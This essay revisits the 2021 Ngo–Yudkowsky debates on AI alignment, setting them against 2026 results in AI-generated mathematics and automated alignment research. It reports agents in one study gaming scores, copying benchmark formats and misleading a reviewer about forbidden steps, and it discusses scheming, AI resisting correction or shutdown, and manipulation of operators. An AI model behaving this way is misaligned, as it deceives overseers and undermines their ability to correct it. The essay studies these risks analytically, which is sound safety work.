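On 4 October, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a system could do science by shallow means, and they agreed on more than they had expected to. Ngo predicted that mathematics is like Go "and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics is shallower than science, but he pointed out that AI had mastered Go and not mathematics. He would be astonished if AI could develop its own nanotechnology before it reached the frontier of human mathematics.

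He also tried to imagine a headline about GPT-4 producing correct science papers, and was fairly sure it would not happen. For GPT-5 his answer was still "largely 'nope'". He then considered whether people could produce such papers within five years by any use of shallow methods. He could not rule out an "incredibly mentally shallow skillful scientist" that thinks 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute, but he suspected that a system able to do science would have accumulated enough shallow learning to amount to something deep.

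### AI mathematics since 2025

The five years ended in October 2026, and by then AI systems were producing research mathematics in bulk. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, an OpenAI vice-president announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found existing solutions. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2021, when he asked whether the clever points that a future GPT made in an argument would be new or ones it had read on the internet.

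In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In August the company published ten more results, which OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as resolving or substantially advancing long-standing problems. It also lists five papers by mathematicians that build on the May result, which is some evidence that the argument contained ideas other people could use and was more than a search that happened to succeed.

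On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. According to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so on most of them it failed or produced nothing the company chose to publish.

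The largest result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. This statement from 1859 bears on how often prime numbers occur. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

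### How much checking a machine can do

Most of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel tests every step against basic logical axioms. Developers have written kernels in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines, far too long for a person to check. The non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Before this kind of checking, the need for human review limited how fast proofs could be verified. When OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

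This supports the distinction that Ngo and Yudkowsky drew between mathematics and science, with one correction. A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that it is the statement people care about. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

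Another prize problem is to determine whether Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound and what it implies about the mass of particles. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part in October, and five physicists accepted it in November after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. They "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

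Five experts can compare one statement with one problem. Yudkowsky's hypothetical act needed only a machine-readable proof of a theorem fixed in advance, and the checking now works for that purpose, though it works less well when the AI also chooses the statement.

### Narrow provers or general models?

Nearly all of this came from general models. The ten August results came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported its release in September as GPT-6 Astra. The October manuscripts came from what OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model", which the company is working to release. Claude, a general assistant, worked with an expert in the Riemann case. Alexander Wei of OpenAI described the Olympiad model as "a next-word prediction machine" that used no tools, in a statement reproduced in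 *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

The closest system to the shallow prover discussed in 2021 dates from May 2026, and *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) evaluated it on open problems. A language model proposes formal proofs, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects them. The most capable version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic version that alternated between proposing and checking solved the same Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Pattern recognition with a separate checker can therefore achieve a lot, as Yudkowsky had allowed. But a general language model still proposes the proofs, and nobody in these cases built the mind Ngo described, which understands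 only mathematics.

The evidence favours Yudkowsky on what people would build first. He said that the profitable uses of AI seemed much more problematic than theorem proving, and laboratories have pursued mathematics as a step towards broader ability. Wei and his colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American how a system that writes complex proofs could help lead to AGI. Yudkowsky's remark about text prediction has also held up well, because the systems that now prove theorems learned from text about nearly everything.

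The same results do not confirm the car comparison, because the laboratories trained their models on mathematics and other tasks together. To test it, somebody would have to train a system on mathematics alone and see what else it could do. The abilities do occur together in one model. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic had reported finding cryptographic weaknesses with Claude a few days before the ten proofs (Willison 2026). A company that sells a general model has little reason to separate these abilities.

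Ngo's view also has some support. He expected a large gap between human-level intelligence and a system that decides to take over the world, and AI has now surpassed most mathematicians on some problems without making that decision. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could prove the Riemann Hypothesis but still struggle with tasks outside abstract fields like mathematics and coding, such as planning a wedding.

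Yudkowsky read the event very differently. He said the hypothesis was the result people had named in advance as a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the announcement to a private company reporting a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is well above ordinary reactor fuel but below weapons grade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given the hypothesis this role in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI asked to prove it converts the solar system into computing hardware. That story is also an objection to the idea that a purely mathematical task is harmless, since more computers help with any hard proof. The hypothesis has now been proved without anything like that happening, though Bostrom was describing a far more powerful system with a fixed goal.

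Yudkowsky's alarm does not contradict what he conceded in 2021, because he was then talking about a shallow prover and a theorem mildly out of reach. It is harder to say whether today's systems are shallow. They do not look shallow on the test he described to Ngo, since open problems are by definition outside the training data, but some of those problems are only just outside it. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that the unsolved part of the problem has no similar techniques to build on and that a solution is probably far off. A proof of that part by a system working alone would be much better evidence of depth than another few hundred manuscripts.

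The case for short-memory systems has held up less well. The October results took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, well within the few days Ngo had in mind. For Navier–Stokes, however, OpenAI used about ten thousand cooperating agents, which finished in under four days, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. Cooperating agents have to pass results to each other, and those results can outlast any one agent's memory, so how long a project can run depends little on how long a single agent stays coherent. Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that nobody could make GPT-3 more powerful by running it at greater search depth, but that this would be possible with the AI he feared. Operators of the newer systems can make them more powerful by buying more hours and more agents.

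None of this mathematics has yet been put to the kind of use that Yudkowsky asked for. Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will even change how physicists work, and the proof belongs to the kind of physics that Ngo had called barely separable from mathematics. The most protective application in sight comes from technology companies, which, according to e15, hope to prove that chips and the software in aircraft and power stations behave as specified. Such proofs could eliminate many of the flaws that attackers, including AI systems, exploit. But they would protect only the people who adopt them, and only against failures that somebody thought to specify, and a laboratory could still train a dangerous AI on verified chips.

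## Could AI do the alignment research instead?

Ngo first countered by proposing that an early AGI do alignment research faster than people can. He had opened the 5 September 2021 session by agreeing that humans would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by the time the problem became that hard.

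### Understanding before power

In his summary of 8 September, Ngo said that AGIs would probably become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and able to perform narrower pivotal acts such as alignment research, before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. He thought these narrower acts needed less agency. He was willing to suppose that, at some level of intelligence, an AI needs the deep patterns Yudkowsky described, and that these lead it to pursue goals in the real world. But he thought there was probably a lot of space between human intelligence and that level, and that developers could get help with alignment from systems in that space.

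He did not expect these systems to work alone. He noted that some things, such as wheels that spin, are trivial for an engineer but very hard for evolution, and suggested that people might similarly achieve much more with a less general AI by filling in its gaps.

Even if AI systems with enough understanding to do alignment research eventually seek power, there might be a period before they do when they could help. That period would have to last long enough for the research to finish, and the systems available during it would have to be good enough to find what people alone would not. Ngo said he was quite uncertain how long it would last.

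### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal would put an AI to work on AI code and human psychology, the two fields he ranked as more dangerous than nanotechnology. Ngo thought these fields looked safer because they involve solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, however people label the work. He thought the danger arises when a problem forces a powerful mind to think about a subject in which harmful strategies are easy to find. He did not say what the harm would be in these two fields, but an AI that can design AI systems could presumably give a successor aims of its own, and one that can predict people in detail could manipulate the people who check its work.

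He concluded from the same ranking that developers who could align an AI well enough for alignment research could perform some other pivotal act with less alignment, and so should do that first. Ngo called this point a crux. The conclusion depends on the ranking, however. If an AI can do useful alignment research without becoming dangerously good at either skill, developers would do better to begin with the research.

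Ngo regarded alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky said that it was "totally not" that, except in the sense that it has some science in it, and that this might be the real crux. They then discussed why science is harder to make safe than mathematics. In the rest of the log, they do not settle how alignment research differs from other research.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a plausible reason why automating alignment research is risky. Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later work exposes the error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. But researchers who wrongly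 judge a very capable AI to be safe may deploy it before anybody finds the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic.

### The circularity objection

On 8 September Yudkowsky said the only way he could think of for somebody barely smarter than a human to upset the gameboard was to build a "Friendly AI", his older term for an aligned one. He had tried to set up a project in which people would do that. Having an AI do it instead, he said, would be a "full-blown chicken-and-egg" problem, because the AI would already have to be fully aligned.

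The objection is stronger against an AI that hands over a complete solution, since people may be unable to tell a good solution from a subtly bad one, than against an AI whose work they can check. Yudkowsky also thought that a first AI could be aligned well enough for one task and no more, so he should allow that a partly aligned system might help people align a slightly stronger one.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan of this kind, drawing on proposals by several other researchers. Developers first confirm that their present AI agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. These agents then work with human researchers to find ways to align the next generation and to estimate how likely it is to scheme. If the estimate is good enough, the new agents join the work of studying their own successors, and humans delegate a little more each time.

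This plan avoids the circularity only if the first agents are not scheming, each step up in ability is small, and somebody judges the evidence correctly at every step. Yudkowsky's objection therefore becomes a question of how far people can rely on their checks of research done by an AI they do not fully trust.

### Three kinds of help

Shah's draft summary of the debate described Ngo's proposal as using narrow AI to do better alignment research. Yudkowsky replied by email that this was "just not plausible". He argued that such systems would be dangerous because of the work they do, however they do it, and that asking for weak, safe systems that could perform world-saving tasks was like asking for "nonwet water". Ngo asked Shah to drop the word "narrow", since his proposal also included weaker AGIs. Shah wrote that he wished the debate had focused more on this claim, which seemed to him a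 major crux.

In the chat that followed, which Shah and Yudkowsky published, Yudkowsky asked what such help would look like concretely. Shah suggested an AI assistant that inspects a neural network and gives its parts names that people can understand. The same assistant or another one could rewrite the network as readable code. Assistants could also search for inputs that would make a system behave badly, so that developers could train on those inputs or use them as a test. Shah thought an AI could do this without being very general or doing the dangerous kind of planning.

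Yudkowsky answered that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean three different things. He thought an AI smart enough to hand over a textbook from the future would be powerful enough to help, but would kill its users. An AI that helps with literature reviews would be safe but far too weak. If literature reviews could save the world, he argued, people should already be trying to spend at least $50 million on them. He considered Shah's examples clever training tricks, which people had always planned to try and which Yudkowsky expected to fall short. He thought better tools for reading a network would give developers stronger evidence that the network was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop.

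Shah agreed that he meant clever training and tools, though he pointed out that training on the bad inputs does change the system. He also withdrew his earlier suggestion, saying that help from AI was "not in fact the crux of disagreement". He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard it is to align the kind of network developers already build. AI assistants would be a great help if Shah was right, but would speed up work that was going to fail if Yudkowsky was right.

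### Checking a method that an AI proposes

AI agents can now do some of the work that Shah described. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models. The faults included flattering users by agreeing with them, obeying disguised harmful requests and making up facts. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the scores and tried again.

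Suppose one of these agents proposes a method to stop a model from stating things it knows to be false when pressured. People must decide whether to rely on the method, and they can start by checking whether the code does what the proposal describes. In the study, each agent had to write a short paper before it saw any results. Another AI compared the paper with the code and rejected the proposal if the two differed or the paper left out an important detail.

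People can then run the method and measure the results. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They combined three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) so that failing to improve on any one of them made the total zero. A method might also make a model honest but useless, so they rejected methods that significantly lowered its scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

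Finally, people can use tests that the agent has never seen. The researchers kept one benchmark hidden, ran the method on a larger model and had an automated auditor, Petri, try to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns. The leading method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and Petri found less bad behaviour in almost every case. These checks matter because the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised against only one benchmark.

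None of this shows whether the method would work on a model with a reason to deceive people. Benchmark writers know the right answers and can recognise a lie, so a model that lied only when it expected not to be caught would pass. A small model is unlikely to behave this way, and an experiment on a model with no motive to deceive cannot show how the method affects that motive. Developers also cannot put a much stronger AI in a position to cause serious harm to see what it does. They have to test something safer and then judge, without an experiment to settle the question, how far the result applies to the case they care about. A mathematician with a machine-checked proof does not have this problem, provided that the proof is of the right statement.

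### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven faults. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass that idea's score. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

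The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could learn from each result and try again, whereas the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of their lead is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at the leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

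The researchers then gave each of 30 new teams of agents a human idea as a starting point, and these teams did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. This is better evidence on Ngo's proposal, because both sets of teams could iterate. It suggests that a researcher's initial idea adds little on problems with a clear score. But people had already decided which faults matter and built or chosen tests to measure them, which is the part Yudkowsky would consider hard.

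A monitor that read the agents' work, including their written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by luck, which one agent described as "just a lottery". Ten agents built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some agents did more than one of these things. None of the reported results came from a cheating method. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or present its evidence selectively.

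### Errors without bad intent

Even an agent that never cheats could mislead its developers. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks with clear success criteria from tasks that humans systematically misjudge. Assessing how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one is a task of the second kind. Developers who train an agent on such a task reward work that looks right to them, so the remaining errors will be mostly ones they do not notice. Ngo had mentioned this problem on 5 September, when he said the best-known worry was an AI that does whatever earns a high rating instead of what the human wants.

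An agent may also make different mistakes from a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.

Combining results is another source of error. Ten papers that each find an AI safe are strong evidence if their mistakes are independent, but much weaker if all ten rest on the same false assumption. Agents that share the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions. Chen and colleagues found that their agents converged on the methods that dominate the published literature. 98% of the proposals for reducing a model's tendency to agree with users trained it on its own non-flattering answers, and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking used variants of one technique.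 This did no harm when a hidden benchmark could show whether the technique worked, but a flaw the benchmark didn't measure would have affected nearly every proposal.

Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of the errors current AI systems make are relatively easy to catch. Their paper came out in May 2026, before Chen and colleagues' study of the ten faults, and is consistent with it. Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can measure partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about those that benchmarks can't. Chen and colleagues also say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

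### When the system is more capable than its checkers

The closest thing to a test of the step-by-step plan is a smaller experiment in the August study. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data, and it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. Published training methods for open models have used hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

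This is a striking result for so little data, but the stronger model was only slightly more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The researchers also reported the same audit score that the search optimised, and they did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. People could still read the conversations and recognise the faults, so the experiment shows that a slightly weaker AI can help correct a stronger one while humans can still judge both.

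Yudkowsky told Shah that he expected the next step to fail. Developers would train an AI in areas where it is too weak to do damage and where people can label its behaviour correctly. A pivotal act would take it far outside those areas, and he expected its ability to carry over but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah saw no particular reason why the training would carry over safely, but no great reason why it would not. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky would never accept that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky's answer relied on his belief that accepting correction goes against the nature of effective planning. The 2026 experiments do not test that belief, because their larger models are only a few times bigger and still within human reach.

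Shah gave a more modest reason for hope. A method that does not solve alignment may still raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes lethal, and that might be enough if the AI that performs a pivotal act is below that level. Automated research on measurable faults could help in this way. But Chen and colleagues warn that more serious faults may appear only in agents that work for days, where each experiment is slow, and that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability. Ngo had proposed using AI to outpace human researchers, but researchers who make AI more capable can use the same agents, and they usually get quicker and clearer feedback.

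Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to study the gap. Researchers can give non-experts a task that only experts can judge, have AI agents do it, and see whether the non-experts catch the errors when given various kinds of help. Experts supply the right answers, so the experiment measures how well a weaker checker can supervise a stronger researcher. It would show which forms of checking fail even when the gap is modest, but no expert could supply the answers for an AI that surpasses them all.

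## Is an AI that only writes plans safer than one that acts?

On 8 September 2021 Ngo suggested another way to get help from a very capable AI, which was to have it write plans but take no action, and let people decide whether to carry the plans out. Yudkowsky replied that a plan strong enough to save the world is dangerous whoever carries it out, although he granted that one version of such a planner would be somewhat safer if developers could build it. His reply depends on what he calls consequentialism, which the two men discussed for the first half of the session.

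### Cats, mice and time machines

Yudkowsky calls a mind or process consequentialist if it selects actions by the outcomes they lead to, whatever those outcomes are. This is unrelated to the word's meaning in ethics, where consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. A commenter traced Yudkowsky's usage to essays he wrote in 2007, which explain it with animals. A squirrel that eats a nut today will have more offspring months later, but it cannot work that out. It eats because evolution made it like food. Chimpanzees can reason a little further. In one experiment, a row of transparent boxes each held the key to the next, and the last held food. Chimpanzees learned to choose a starting key that led to the food over one that led nowhere.

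Yudkowsky found the idea hard to get across. He said that whenever he described it, people invented a slightly different kind of thinking and concluded that the idea did not apply to it. He compared them to inventors of perpetual motion machines who lose the argument over one design and return with a more complicated one.

In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo tried to locate consequentialism in an animal's brain. The visual cortex recognises objects, which he saw as pattern recognition rather than a search for good results. Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that no animal consists entirely of visual cortex. He called the whole cat a "baby consequentialist", because if the mouse runs a different way, the cat moves differently and still catches it.

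Ngo suggested that the consequentialism must then lie between the part of the cat's brain that sees the mouse and the part that moves the legs. Yudkowsky thought it was harder to pin down than that. After a cat fails to catch a mouse, many parts of its brain change slightly, and later the cat uses the changed parts. They all help it catch mice because past successes and failures shaped them, even if none of them is searching for anything at the time. If he is right, finding no planner in any part of an AI would not show that its behaviour is free of planning.

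His second illustration is a time machine, which has no mind. He once wrote an unpublished story about a time traveller in a universe where history must be consistent. The people who built the time machine die, though no one intended their deaths, because if they had lived they would have prevented the journey that the loop requires. He later asked people to imagine a paperclip maximiser, an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips, as a faulty time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, a strong enough search for paperclips will find that option. His published version of the time-machine idea is a device called the Outcome Pump.

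Yudkowsky acknowledged that no superintelligence would be as powerful as this time machine, which could pick winning lottery numbers. The illustration also assumes a search over every possible output, and Ngo asked why a trained AI should have anything like that. He said training could produce many kinds of mind that score well, and asked why we should expect a strong general one. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how hard developers optimise. A difficult problem contains many smaller ones, and he expected training to find a few overlapping patterns that solve them all before it found a separate trick for each. This is an empirical guess about training, and the time machine illustration provides no evidence for it.

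### A planner for situations that do not exist

Ngo first described an AI that plans much better than any human and only writes the plans down. Yudkowsky asked how the AI would choose which plans to write, and why it should matter that people relay them. If an AI designed a nanomachine, a laboratory would make the same molecule whether the AI sent the DNA sequence itself or a person read the sequence and retyped it in an email.

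Ngo replied that the visual cortex recognizes objects, but not in order to bring about an outcome, so perhaps a planner could pick out plans in the same way. He guessed that Yudkowsky would object that an AI rewarded for plans people like will learn to write plans people like, which may not be good ones. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be consequentialism again, with human approval as the outcome, but he would have objected even if the training worked perfectly. In his view, a plan is a path through time to a chosen outcome, so a system that writes good plans is selecting outcomes, however it works internally.

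After a break, Ngo made the proposal more precise. Developers would give the system a goal and a real or hypothetical situation, and it would produce a plan for reaching the goal from that situation. The system would write plans that achieve goals without trying to achieve any goal in its actual situation. In his summary two days later, he wrote that such a system does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

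Yudkowsky accepted that this described a coherent system, and that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he raised three concerns. Training on hypothetical questions might produce a system that also cared about other things, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about other things too. Even if training gave developers exactly what they wanted, a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to its actual readers. And if somebody described the real world to the system as its next hypothetical, it would become the dangerous planner without any internal change.

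Soares expected some readers to object that the planner only describes what would work, while a dangerous AI does it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. He meant that a programmer could add a single line of code to connect the planner's output to something that carries out instructions.

That line would be easy to write, but the argument leaves open who would write it. A careful developer could refuse, which would make the planner safer for as long as that developer controlled it. But Yudkowsky had assumed from the start that other people would soon have the code. The companies that build the strongest models have also added the line themselves. For example, the Claude agents that looked for alignment methods in August 2026 wrote their own code, ran it and acted on the results, because that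 made them useful.

### Can people check the plan?

Ngo looked for a version in which people would see only the broad outline of a plan, which leaves less room for harmful details. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a perfectly safe one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He then asked what outline Ngo had in mind, and why people had not already thought of it if they could follow it. He argued that an AI would have to understand many complicated things in the world to find an outline that was hard to find, which would make it dangerous, and that an easily found outline would not save the world. Ngo said that he was not imagining any particular plan and only wanted to be clear about consequentialism.

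Yudkowsky's dilemma oversimplifies, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as machine-readable proofs. A person who can check an answer does not have to trust whoever found it. But a world-saving plan may not be like this. In November, Yudkowsky told Shah to think concretely about an AI that sends megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators, which lay trillions of atoms in place. No human could check what all those instructions were for.

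Shah gave the best argument for having a human read the plan. In his published emails with Yudkowsky, he wrote that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. He thought there was a reasonable chance that this protection would last up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act, as he did for AI help on alignment research.

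Yudkowsky conceded less in these emails than he had in September. He said that unexecuted plans were not a significant improvement if people were meant to use them to save the world, and that plans too weak to have large consequences would be useless. This is compatible with his September position, because he was then discussing a planner that answered questions about imaginary situations, while in November he was discussing plans that people would carry out. But his September concession therefore covers little of what anyone would want a planner for.

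### Ninety-nine per cent and one per cent

Ngo still thought training could influence what a planner spends its effort on. He distinguished the part of a plan that cooperates with the people carrying it out from the part that works against them. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good part. Ngo conceded that the two parts could not be separated and were not different in kind, but thought one might be much larger than the other.

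He then asked whether developers could get systems only somewhat beyond human ability to spend 99% of their time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He did not expect the AI itself to think in these two categories. He said that humans have no fundamental division between moving around and thinking either, but that evolution has produced a significant internal split between them.

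Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished working out that a certain action would kill them.

Yudkowsky is right, at least for a system that strong. An AI that spent 1% of a hundred-day design project scheming against its operators would spend a whole day on it, and a fast AI could do a great deal of thinking in a day. Harm depends on whether the AI completes a workable scheme and has a reason to use it, and neither depends much on how it spent the rest of its time. Ngo's figure would be more reassuring for a weaker system whose schemes people could recognise and stop, and he did say he was thinking of less advanced AIs than Yudkowsky was.

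Ngo summarized Yudkowsky as arguing that no training regime leads to the 99% split. Yudkowsky narrowed this claim to the training regimes that people come up with first, in the few months or years before somebody else destroys the world.

### Soares's laser

Soares thought that Yudkowsky had not fully explained himself, and on 12 September he wrote his own version of the argument. He argued that saving the world seems to need a long sequence of clever actions that force history into a narrow range of outcomes, because if a short sequence of obvious actions were enough, people could just start. He asked readers to imagine that somebody hands them such a plan without saying where it came from. His example was a plan for becoming rich and admired by founding a technology company.

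Most such plans would fail. A plan that succeeds nearly every time, whatever competitors do, must include ways to notice and respond to trouble. It might include instructions for analysing rivals' psychology far better than any human could and putting pressure on their weak points. Such a plan is alarming even if it came from a process with no goals of its own. Soares thought the same was true if people and an AI revised the plan together along the way, because they would still have to correct course to succeed.

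The steps of a plan must also not work against each other. If a plan tells somebody to trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, the person ends up with one orange fewer. Yudkowsky had compared a mind whose thoughts work together to a laser, in which the particles of light travel in step, and Soares used the same comparison. He added that the mathematics behind this claim doesn't determine the direction of the laser. If he sees a plan clever enough to control history, he can be fairly confident that its steps serve some goal, but not that the goal is good.

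The laser analogy explains why shutting down the AI is difficult. To hit a small, distant target, a laser must be able to refocus in fog and change direction when there are mirrors. People who switch off the AI are like fog, and people who adjust its goals are like mirrors. Developers therefore want a plan that overcomes nearly every obstacle but gives way to a particular few. Yudkowsky wrote "GOOD ANALOGY" under this passage.

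Soares guessed that Ngo understood the argument, and might even accept it, but took it as a reason to save the world without lasers rather than to learn how to control them, as Yudkowsky did. On this reading, Ngo took AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence that AI built from shallower patterns could do enough. It is a good guess, since Ngo kept returning to systems below the dangerous level. Ngo did not confirm it in the log, but he later wrote that by then he could have come up with an analogy about as good as the laser one. He still did not know whether Yudkowsky found the idea more convincing because Yudkowsky understood it better or because he trusted abstractions more.

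### Why an AI might resist correction

The laser lacks corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it lets humans correct, redirect or shut it down without resisting, which would be unnecessary if its goals were exactly right. Yudkowsky, who says he introduced the concept, meant it to cover the motives that would keep a system from wanting to kill its makers after they had built it slightly wrong. Soares told Shah that its purpose was to survive a civilisation's failure to do the job properly on the first try.

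MIRI researchers had tried to describe such an AI mathematically by finding a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it, that would make an AI accept being switched off without making it try to get switched off. Soares listed some of the failures. In some versions, the AI would try to persuade people to shut it down whenever things were going badly. In others, it would bet at absurd odds that nobody would press the button. In others, it was not corrigible at all, and might destructively scan a person's brain, despite their protests, to find out what they wanted. When Shah asked about MIRI's 2015 paper on the problem, Soares replied that they had hoped to show that the tension between corrigibility and effective planning was only superficial, but that "we failed."

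A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof of impossibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not claim to have a proof. Yudkowsky said that a roomful of workshop participants had spent several days on the problem, and that none of their increasingly complicated proposals held up. That is modest effort for a problem on which he thinks everybody's life depends. He also mentioned proposals from outside MIRI, which he thought failed for reasons its researchers had already considered.

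Shah suggested cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI is uncertain what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence of it. Such an AI would ask questions and be careful about irreversible actions. He agreed that it would eventually stop accepting corrections, but thought that by then it should have learned what people want. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to set its starting assumptions so that this happens, and that if somebody did, the AI would not need to be corrigible. He added that an AI with the wrong assumptions would also ask questions early on and stop listening later.

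Soares gave three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept a correction. It may be corrigible. It may be pursuing good goals and see that the correction helps. Or it may be pursuing some other goal and judge that accepting the correction would harm that goal less than being shut down. A test in which the AI accepts the correction does not distinguish between these cases. This makes it hard to rely on good behaviour in weak systems, whether the AI only writes plans or also acts.

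Shah then questioned the claim that strong plans themselves resist correction. He asked whether a much more intelligent Soares would be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation improve its world and let the aliens correct the plan. Soares answered that he could, but would not be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger requires a planner with bad motives. If so, a planner with acceptable motives should be able to write plans that allow for correction.

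Soares agreed that if somebody had a powerful optimiser that did nothing except produce plans of this kind, the problem would be mostly solved. He thought the hard part was aiming the optimiser, and that having it write plans without executing them contributed "not nothing, but very little" to that. This is a better statement of the pessimists' case than the claim that the danger lies in the plan, because a powerful plan can include respect for shutdown if its writer wants it to. Developers would have to know what the planner wants, and they don't learn that just by having it write plans instead of acting.

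### Obedience as a goal

Ngo had raised a more direct solution at the end of the 5 September session. He thought a mind could have obedience as its rough goal as easily as it could have paperclips. He expected that training an AI on a large amount of data that rewarded obedience would produce a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes act against that instinct, but he thought such a constraint would be a good start.

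Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise one's genes in later generations, which hardly anybody has. Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them pursue it directly. This is a fair reply, because an AI trained on human writing would have a concept of obedience. Yudkowsky maintained that strong optimisation produces things that correlated with the target during training, rather than the target itself.

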